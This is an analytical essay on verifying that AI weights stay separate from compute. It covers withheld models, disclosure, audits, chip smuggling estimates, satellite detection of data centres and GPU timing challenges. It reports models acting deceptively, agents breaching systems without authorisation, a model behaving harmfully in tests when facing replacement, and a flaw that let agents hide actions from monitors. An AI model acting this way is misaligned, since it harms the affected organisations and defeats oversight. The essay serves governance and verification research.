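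On 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as OpenAI's new model for the hardest projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the product that followed the cancelled one, but does not say whether the two share a base model. If they do, most of what GPT-6.1 Astra had learned reached the public, even though OpenAI kept its word about GPT-6.1.

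Outsiders had quite good evidence that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because they could easily see that nobody could buy it. They had much less evidence about why. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, attributes the safety explanation to the New York Times, while Digital Trends and Mediafax both draw on the Wall Street Journal. The only source that either of those two reports names for the model's behaviour is Jain, who works for OpenAI. The lack of a release also gave outsiders no evidence about what OpenAI's researchers were running.

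### Why a model kept inside the company is still on the chips

When a company serves a model to the public, its engineers load the weights onto chips, and software controls whose requests reach them. The company can withhold the model from the public just by changing that software to accept requests only from staff. The weights can stay in the same memory on the same machines. A model withheld this way does not meet the definition of separation at all, because its weights are already on deployment compute.

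A company can also use a lot of hardware on a model it never releases. In reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the recent progress, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high scores more likely. Each attempt is inference, and a large training run can involve running thousands of copies of the model for weeks. A rule that permits training but forbids inference would therefore make little sense for this kind of training. Cancelling a release may free chips for such work.

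Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people in the industry want companies to keep their strongest models for internal use only, while others want them to stop training new ones. Under the first policy, the models that worry people most would run every day on some of the world's largest collections of chips, and the public would have no product to examine.

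An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

Sometimes a withheld model's output shows that it is running. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. The companies chose to publish these proofs, so outsiders could learn that the models were in use without visiting a data centre. But a company that wanted to conceal a model could use it for private work, such as designing its successor, so a lack of published results would not show that a model was idle.

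Even the companies' statements about internal use tend to come late. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with those models. In the card, OpenAI discloses that it had been using both models internally, under controls similar to those for outside users. It also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has released externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning help with building better AI. This leaves open whether an internal model had already met the threshold.

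### Anthropic's archive of retired models

Anthropic openly keeps weights that it mostly does not run. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promises to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. One stated purpose is to be able to make old models available again.

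Anthropic's promise does not cover a model that it trains but neither releases nor uses much. The promise also omits the details that someone verifying separation would need most: where the files are, how many copies there are, and who may load them. The archive could be tiny, since twenty models of 1 TB each would fit on one large hard disk.

Anthropic retires models because serving them is expensive. The company says the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number, and *Model deprecations* explains that retirement makes room for new releases. The price of chips therefore gives the company a reason to leave the weights of an old model in storage when few people want to use it. That price would not keep a dangerous new model in storage, because running it would be worth the expense.

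A company may keep running a model after retiring it, so retirement does not prove that the weights are kept apart from the hardware. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, on 5 January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Paying users of Anthropic's website could still use the model afterwards, and developers could request access. Anthropic announced this exception, but it could load any other file in the archive just as easily without announcing it.

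Anthropic's reasons for keeping the archive also show why developers may prefer storing models to deleting them. Anthropic wants researchers to be able to compare old models with new ones, and it takes seriously the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences about being retired. It also worries about safety, because Claude Opus 4 resorted to harmful behaviour in fictional test scenarios when it faced replacement and had no other options. A treaty requiring deletion would conflict with Anthropic's promise, but in principle a treaty could require separation without doing so.

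### What the Medicare breach shows about disclosure

In June 2026, one or more of OpenAI's models breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September. The report came 72 to 101 days after the breach and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of it, depending on the exact dates in June and August.

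OpenAI did not know about the incident for at least a month, and after discovering it, did not immediately tell the government. A law requiring companies to report incidents within three days of discovery would have shortened only the second part of the delay. To shorten the first part, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its own models better. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that the company had responded badly.

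In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August, OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.

These incidents make a company's statements less reliable, even when the company is honest. OpenAI wrongly believed that certain models were confined to certain systems. A company could similarly be wrong that nobody is running a stored model, for example if a researcher started a job without managers knowing, or if an agent with access to the file started one itself.

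If a verifier relied on disclosure, and disclosure came as quickly as it did in the Medicare case, detection would take at least ten weeks. A company could load a forbidden model, get what it wanted and delete the logs long before then.

### What evaluators, auditors and regulators could find

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Embedded evaluators are people from outside organisations who work inside an AI company and watch what it does. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. Neither pledge is backed by a legal penalty, so a company that broke its promise would mainly damage its reputation.

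METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this because they did not have enough access.

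To notice a stored model being run, an embedded evaluator would need to see the log of the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips) and the log of who has opened the weight files. With both logs and a complete list of the company's clusters, the evaluator could probably catch an ordinary employee who loaded a forbidden model. But executives who wanted to hide such a model could leave a cluster off the list or copy the weights to a drive that keeps no log.

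Embedded evaluators are also effectively inspectors, so a government that refused foreign visitors would be unlikely to let foreign evaluators work in its laboratories all year. A private company may agree more readily, particularly if it can choose evaluators it trusts and end the arrangement when it likes, but that control makes the evidence less convincing to a rival.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that relies on auditors. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules about access to weights, but could detect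 that a stored model was in use only if the auditor could also see what was running. A company could refuse to allow this.

Illinois has gone further by passing a law, SB 315, but its audits begin in 2028, too late to observe any of the 2026 pauses as they happened. Whether the audits could expose a hidden run will depend largely on what records auditors see. If a company runs a forbidden model on ten days of the year, an auditor who checks what is running on one random day has a 2.7% chance of catching it. An auditor who reads a full year's log of every job will catch it, provided that nobody at the company has edited the log. A fine for false records would give staff a reason not to edit the log, but it would not help the auditor find an edit.

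The European Commission has stronger formal powers under the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

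These powers are poorly suited to verifying separation, however. The Act mainly concerns models on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches that market. It may therefore not cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released. Even where the Act applies, evaluating a model that its developer has supplied would show what the model can do, but not whether another copy was running elsewhere. The Commission would do better to demand usage records, since the threat of a large fine might discourage a company from falsifying them. That threat would be a much weaker deterrent to a government that runs the model itself.

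### Employees who talk

An employee with the right access may see directly what auditors have to reconstruct from records. In a report that relied on such employees, Mills told the public about powerful unreleased models that no regulator had described. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year.

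Mills did not name the employees, which protects them but prevents readers from judging what each one had seen. "More than two dozen sources" could include people who had used the models and people who had only heard about them. A verifier would want specifics it could compare with other evidence, such as the date of a run, the cluster and the name of the model.

Employees cannot punish a company, and those who report one may lose their jobs or be sued. Some laws reduce this risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. Such a law does little to protect a researcher in a country that imprisons people for revealing state secrets.

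How likely a leak is depends on how many people know. Suppose that each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year, and that they decide independently. With $n$ such people, the chance of at least one report is

$$1 - 0.95^{n},$$

which is 64% for twenty people but only 14% for three. Loading a stored model onto two servers takes very few people, while running it across a whole data centre would normally involve many more. Employees are therefore better at exposing large violations than small ones. The real chances are probably lower than the formula suggests, because people who work together do not decide independently. One threat from a manager can silence all of them at once.

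Silence from employees is weak evidence of compliance. If a verifier initially puts the chance of cheating at 20%, and cheating on the larger scale would have a 64% chance of producing a report within a year, then a year without reports lowers the chance of cheating to about 8%. If only three people would know about the cheating, a year without reports lowers it only to about 18%.

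## Hidden chips and what can be counted from outside

A government that runs AI models itself can turn away auditors and imprison employees who talk, but it still needs chips. Outsiders can count these without entering a building, either by following chips from the factory to their owners or by looking for the data centres that house them. Both methods miss some chips, and anyone verifying that weights are kept apart from hardware needs to know how many copies of a model the missed chips could run.

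### From the factory to the owner

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the very few companies that can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, the main maker of advanced processors, also dominates the packaging step that joins them to fast memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

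If these firms shared their records, a verifier could log each chip as it left the factory and follow it through testing, packaging, sale and installation. The number leaving one step should match the number arriving at the next, so a shortfall would show where chips had gone missing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, partly because an agreement could halt production at the few existing factories if tracking failed.

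Without those records, analysts have to work from what companies publish. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. The research group Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this revenue among Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, then checks the result against each company's capital spending (*Methodology*, 2026).

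Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Even a 1% error in the world total would amount to 202,000 chips.

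Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the gap does not prove that any particular shipment was illegal. The comparison also depends on both countries publishing their figures, and a state building a secret reserve could stop publishing its own.

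Scher and Thiergart have other reasons, besides the possibility of small sites working together, for preferring to track chips rather than search for buildings. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find. Chips are also closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would regulate. Tracking chips makes even more sense when the goal is to keep weights apart from hardware, because copies of a finished model can run in different places without communicating.

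Scher and Thiergart's method has two stages, and only the first works from outside. A verifier locates the chips at some starting point, such as the factory, and then makes sure they stay where they are. The second stage would use inspectors and security cameras, or chips that report their own location. A verifier with none of these can trace a chip to its buyer's site but cannot tell whether it is still there a month later.

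According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though no court has established this. Finding the gap required a count at the sites as well as import records.

Tracking is harder still when a state makes its own chips, because it also controls the factory's records. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. That is a small share of the world's supply but enough for some very large installations. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, to run its models rather than train them. The report relies on unnamed sources,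 and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

### How many chips were smuggled into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its efforts to enforce the rules give some idea of how many chips a powerful government can miss even when it is trying to track them.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock, roughly a third of China's, and similar to the total capacity that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

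One of the two kinds of evidence Epoch used concerns chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, and comes from indictments and investigative journalism. Epoch's list of alleged cases adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that capacity. One is Megaspeed. In the other, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages suggest they believe at least half of the equipment did.

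Evidence of resale comes from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One seller described an order of 2,000 chips.

Epoch made a separate estimate from each kind of evidence by running a simulation many times with random values for every uncertain input. The diversion estimate starts from the list of cases, adjusts down for false or exaggerated allegations, and adjusts up for undetected smuggling. The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a middleman.

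| Estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The largest uncertainty in estimating diversion is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected. Epoch's median estimate is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10–80%, but a footnote gives 10–60%. If the detected cases amounted to 200,000 H100-equivalents, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 800,000 at 25%, and 2 million at 10%.

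The combined interval is narrower than either of the others because Epoch averaged random draws from the two estimates, which lets their errors partly cancel. This may make the result look more certain than it is, because both estimates depend on investigative journalism and Epoch says that some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached a fairly similar total of 452,000, partly by extending an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security. That earlier work also inspired Epoch's resale model, so the agreement is not fully independent.

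The estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips shows how far a count based on legal sales can be wrong. In China's case, such a count could miss about a third of the country's capacity. The estimate doesn't show how many chips China is keeping secret, because smugglers hid them from American regulators and the buyers may be using them in ordinary data centres that anybody can see.

The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow. A state that had promised to keep a model off its own chips could send the weights abroad and run them there. Even a perfect count of the chips within its borders would miss this.

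### Finding the building

A large data centre is hard to disguise because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat, and removing that heat takes fans, chillers or cooling towers, usually on the roof or beside the building. Analysts can count and measure these in a satellite image, estimate how much heat they can remove, and infer how much power the chips can draw. Dividing that power by what each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips.

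The analysts first need to know where to look. Epoch combines satellite images with building permits, company documents and other public records. 404 Media describes how Epoch did this for Colossus 2, a very large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The owner had installed gas turbines across the border in Mississippi, and Epoch used permits for the turbines along with land-use maps and pictures of the cooling equipment. Local authorities in the United States routinely publish such documents. A government that refuses inspection may not, and analysts would then have to rely more on satellite images.

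Koopmanschap and Barten report that the buildings in Epoch's catalogue of data centres house only 15% of the world's frontier chips. Epoch was looking for the largest and most visible sites, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden. But the figure shows that analysts have traced far more chips to an owner than to a building, and the building matters more to a verifier who wants to watch the chips afterwards.

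### Huawei's campus at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch published a study of a Huawei-owned data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The campus has less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Cottier and Bye's (2026) summary of the findings, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how analysts can infer what a site is for and whether it is running from a few dated satellite images. Builders began clearing land for three zones in October 2023, but only two later got the dense cooling that AI chips need. By 11 June 2025 the first building was complete, and some of its cooling fans appeared as coloured smears in the image. A satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in a different place in each colour. Epoch concluded that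 the fans were turning and the building was in use.

An image from 5 March 2026 showed water vapour over some of that building's cooling towers. Another building had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch judged that it was not yet at full capacity. By 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building was running by 18 August. Over this period Epoch's estimate for the campus rose from 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 170 megawatts (MW).

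The second of these buildings could have started full operation on any of the 68 days between the March and May images. A gap that long hardly matters when measuring a construction project that takes years, but it is a serious problem for detecting breakout, because a prover could load a model onto an existing fleet and remove it again between two images.

Epoch could check its power estimate against other equipment. The cooling in four buildings, one of which was not yet running, could support 286 MW of computing. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW. These figures are close enough that a large error in the power estimate is unlikely.

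The number of chips is less certain because satellite images don't show what is in the racks. Epoch inferred from Huawei's sales that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. It also assumed that 76% of the rack space was occupied, the reported average for the whole Horinger development area. If every rack were full, the same calculation would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Full and partly empty racks would look the same from above, so this outside estimate depends partly on an occupancy figure reported from inside China.

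El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) gives the authorities' figure of about 150,000 petaflops for the entire area, which has 62 data-centre projects at various stages. A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Epoch's estimate for Huawei's campus alone converts to 160,000 petaflops. The two figures may still be compatible, because Epoch counts 8-bit operations, and chips usually perform only half as many 16-bit operations per second. If the authorities counted 16-bit operations, Huawei's campus would supply about half of the official total. El Español does not give the precision, so the comparison can neither confirm nor refute either figure. An agreement that relied on declared capacity would first have to specify the precision.

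Horinger was also an easy case because Huawei had announced the project and the local government published a notice when another building was finished. The study shows that outsiders can measure a large site at a known location, but it did not test whether they could find one that its owner wanted to hide.

The images also could not show whose models the chips were running. Local officials say that more than 80% of Horinger's capacity serves Beijing, about 400 km away. At another large site in the region, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If a Chinese company promised to separate one model's weights from its chips, satellites would not reveal which of these buildings the promise covered or whether the company had kept it.

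### The threshold of 10,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable from outside if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Their argument starts from the cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building of only about 2,000 m² |
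| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Like ordinary air conditioning |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A group of tall cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. However, a hundred chips and their cooling fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

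The evidence that satellites can use these differences comes from a single classifier, a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies whether a building is a data centre. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on one analysis, and that a more determined search might find smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may already be able to do so.

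The classifier must also reject other buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often it mistook them for data centres. If a country had 100,000 buildings of a suitable size and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate. An intelligence agency may be able to handle that many, and Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming the results with other methods.

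Electricity records could help with that. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws roughly constant power day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. The verifier would also need the electricity company to hand over its records.

Satellites also measure heat rather than computing capacity, and the capacity behind a given amount of heat depends on the chip. The conversion from 10 MW to 10,000 H100-equivalents holds only for Nvidia's H100. At Horinger, 10 MW of Huawei's chips provide only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. At a site in Nebraska described in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the same power currently provides about 8,400, and Epoch expects this to reach nearly 23,000 by late 2028 as Google installs newer chips. If the smallest detectable site remains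 at 10 MW, the amount of computing that can go undetected will keep growing.

All of this assumes that the owner does nothing to hide the site. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. A state can keep a site out of the grid's records by generating its own power, and can weaken the satellite evidence by making the building look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining these methods because they are independent, so one may detect a site that the other misses. That is reasonable for a site missed by accident, but a state hiding a site would presumably try to defeat both.

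Their only upper limit on the size of a hidden fleet comes from tracking chips. If about a million chips are unaccounted for, no hidden cluster can contain more than that. Satellite imagery and chip tracking therefore work best together, but the range between what satellites can reliably find and what chip records can rule out is very wide.

### How many copies a hidden fleet could hold

The 1 TB model from earlier needs at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 16 if they come in servers of eight. The number of copies that a fleet of $N$ such chips can hold is therefore about

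$$\frac{N}{16}.$$

A shipping container with 100 chips could hold six copies of the model. A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can detect if it isn't concealed, could hold 625. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000, which could hold about 41,000 copies.

These figures account only for memory, not for how fast the copies would run, how many people they could serve, or whether the owner could supply the electricity. Long conversations also take up memory, so a practical service might use more chips for each copy.

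The figure of 41,000 copies is also rough because it relies on H100-equivalents, which are not physical chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of an H100, which ignores memory. Epoch puts the smuggled total at about 466,000 actual chips. If each had 80 GB of memory, they could hold only about 29,000 copies. But many are Nvidia's newer B200s, and a single server with eight of those can hold the whole model. If every smuggled chip were a B200, they could hold about 58,000 copies. The estimate of 41,000 lies between these two figures.

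Training a frontier model is a very different task. It requires an enormous number of operations, and the chips have to exchange results constantly while they work. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second. If 10,000 of them sustained 40% of that speed, a run of this size would take

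$$\frac{10^{27}}{10^4 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

or nearly eight years. By then the model would be badly out of date. Epoch's comparison with Horinger implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which could finish the same run in under a month at the same efficiency.

Each group of 16 chips can load a finished model's weights and start answering questions without repeating this long calculation or waiting for any other group. A hidden fleet of 10,000 chips, with less than 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2, could therefore run hundreds of copies of a model that it could not have trained in a useful time.

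The groups also don't have to be in the same place. At about a kilowatt per chip, each group needs 16 kilowatts, so an owner could spread 625 copies over hundreds of ordinary buildings, none of which would have the cooling towers that analysts look for in satellite images. Large training runs are harder to split up this way, although better methods for training across distant sites are making it easier.

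Fleets at the upper end of the range are dangerous for both reasons. If 660,000 H100-equivalents could work together as efficiently as chips in a single data centre, they would complete the run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about six weeks. Larger models would make hidden fleets less useful, because each copy would need more chips. A 10 TB model would need at least 125 chips, which would take 16 full servers, so 10,000 chips could hold only 78 copies. Compressing the weights would make hidden fleets more useful by reducing the number of chips each copy needs.

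An agreement against training could thus tolerate some hidden chips that an agreement on separation could not. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would require monitoring of as few as 16 H100s, just enough for one copy of the 1 TB model. The site they expect outsiders to find is 625 times larger.

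## Testing hardware from a distance

Counting chips from outside shows how many copies of a model a country could run, but not what its chips are running. If the prover has declared its chips, a verifier can learn more remotely by sending each machine a timed challenge or requesting a signed statement about its software or location. These methods don't cover undeclared chips.

### Four tests for a suspect chip

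Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried four kinds of challenge on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100. The challenges are meant to reveal how heavily someone is using a chip. In the hardest setting they considered, the owner may have tampered with both the chip and the server around it, so the verifier can't trust any reading the machine reports about itself and can only check whether an answer is correct and how long it took. Monfared and colleagues do not discuss keeping weights apart from hardware, but one of their challenges is directly relevant to it.

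The test of parallel work resembles Bitcoin mining. The verifier sends a random number, called a salt, and the chip has to find an $x$ for which

$$H(\text{salt}, x) < \text{target},$$

where $H$ is a hash function. Nobody can predict a hash, so the chip has to try many values, and thousands of its small processors can search at once. The verifier confirms a solution by computing a single hash. If another program is using the chip, solutions arrive more slowly, but they also arrive irregularly because the search depends on luck. The standard deviation of the solving time equals its mean, so the average over $n$ puzzles has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A 10% slowdown would stand out by two standard deviations only after about 400 puzzles.

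Sequential work has much steadier timing. Here the chip starts from a number $g$ and squares it $T$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number $N$, to reach

$$y = g^{2^T} \bmod N.$$

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed up the chain. Anyone who knows the prime factors of $N$ can take a shortcut, so the verifier must keep those factors secret from the prover. In one experiment the chip ran 256 such chains in parallel, each about a million squarings long.

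For matrix multiplication, the chip multiplies two square tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, with 32,768 rows each. Multiplications like this make up more than 90% of the arithmetic in a large language model, and recent GPUs have special circuits for them. To check the product $C$ without repeating the work, the verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, $r$, and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. A wrong product passes each comparison at most half the time, so it passes all five at most 1 time in 32 if the verifier makes five comparisons, each with a new $r$. Five comparisons take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication, so the verifier doesn't need an expensive chip of its own.

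The remaining test checks where data is stored. The verifier has the prover load a large block of random data into the chip's own memory. Later, at an unpredictable moment, the verifier sends fresh random numbers, and the chip must combine them with data scattered across the block and return a hash. This is quick if the block is still in the chip's memory. It takes longer if the prover has moved the block to the server's ordinary memory to make room for something else, because the chip then has to fetch the data over a slower connection.

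Monfared and colleagues ran the first two tests on an Nvidia T4, a small older GPU, and the other two on an H100, in some cases while language models ran on the same chip.

| Test | Chip | Measured result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | T4 | Slower beside a model using 2 GB of memory, and slower still beside one using 9 GB | The chip is busy |
| Sequential work | T4 | Slower when a model competed for the same general-purpose circuits | The chip is busy |
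| Matrix multiplication | H100 | Slower beside larger models | The chip is busy, probably with AI work |
| Residence of data | H100 | More than 350 milliseconds slower when a 60 GB block was in the server's memory | How much room the chip has for anything else |

### Busy chips and full chips

The residence test is the only one a verifier can use to check whether a chip has room for forbidden weights. The others can run on a chip that already holds a model, as the parallel test did when a model took up 9 GB of the T4's memory. A slow answer shows that something else is running, which could be an approved chatbot. A model could still be loaded but idle when the answer is fast, because a fast answer shows only that little else is running at that moment.

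A verifier could instead require each chip to solve puzzles constantly at full speed, leaving the prover no computing capacity for a model. Showing that chips are out of use this way would be expensive, since ten thousand H100s would draw about 10 MW around the clock. Monfared and colleagues found that even their own continuous tests noticeably raised power use, and that the parallel and sequential tests slowed the model the chip was supposed to be running. The residence test had almost no effect on power use or model speed because it does nothing between challenges.

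The test uses up memory, and a 60 GB block leaves only 20 GB of an H100's 80 GB free. The 1 TB model from earlier would still fit, but its weights would need 50 chips instead of 13. In servers of eight chips, that means 56 chips instead of 16, so a fleet of 10,000 chips could hold 178 copies instead of 625. A larger block would leave less room for both forbidden and permitted weights. The test therefore suits chips that the prover has set aside better than chips that serve customers, and the natural way to extend it is to fill the whole memory.

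In the experiment, the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, was too big to share the chip with the block, so part of the block spilled into the server's memory and the answers came late. The researchers waited a random time between zero and two minutes before each challenge, which gives about 1,440 challenges a day. If a prover displaced the block for only 1% of the day, each challenge would have a 1% chance of exposing the displacement, and a full day's challenges would almost certainly expose it.

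That calculation assumes the verifier can always recognise a late answer. Monfared and colleagues did not set a threshold for lateness or measure how often the test would give a false alarm or miss a violation. With 10,000 chips, the verifier would send 14.4 million challenges a day, so even one false alarm per million challenges would produce about 14 false accusations daily. The researchers also placed the block in one memory or the other themselves, which made the test much easier than catching a state that was trying to deceive them. They did try reading the block in advance, which shortened the delay but did not hide it.

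They also concede that a different GPU of the same model could answer in the tested chip's place. Small rounding differences in the arithmetic show which model of GPU did the calculation, but not which individual chip. If every chip has its own block, a prover gains little from this, because the second chip gives up as much memory as the first one frees. But if many chips share the same block, one could answer for all the rest.

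### What nanoseconds can show

The residence test distinguishes data held in a chip's memory from data held in the memory of its host server. A prover with a whole data centre could also keep the data in another server, and detecting this requires much finer timing.

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya (2026) estimates that reading a piece of data from a server's own memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Fetching it from another server over a fast data-centre network takes about 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds. If the verifier asks for an unpredictable piece of data, an honest server can read it locally, but a server that has moved the data elsewhere must wait for the network. Cankaya thinks the difference should be easy to see on a carefully tuned connection, where nearly all the random variation in timing stays within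 80 nanoseconds.

The verifier would have to measure this right beside the server. Light in an optical fibre covers only about 200 metres in a microsecond, and delays on the public internet can vary by thousands of microseconds. The method therefore needs a probe that the verifier controls inside the prover's building, even though it resembles remote questioning. Cankaya says he knows of nobody who has demonstrated a network probe that can tell one server's memory from another's in this way. His draft lists the basic measurements, such as response times at different points in the network, as work still to do.

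Monfared and colleagues could test hardware from farther away because each of their challenges makes the chip read a lot of data. The small delays add up to hundreds of milliseconds, which is long enough to notice from another city.

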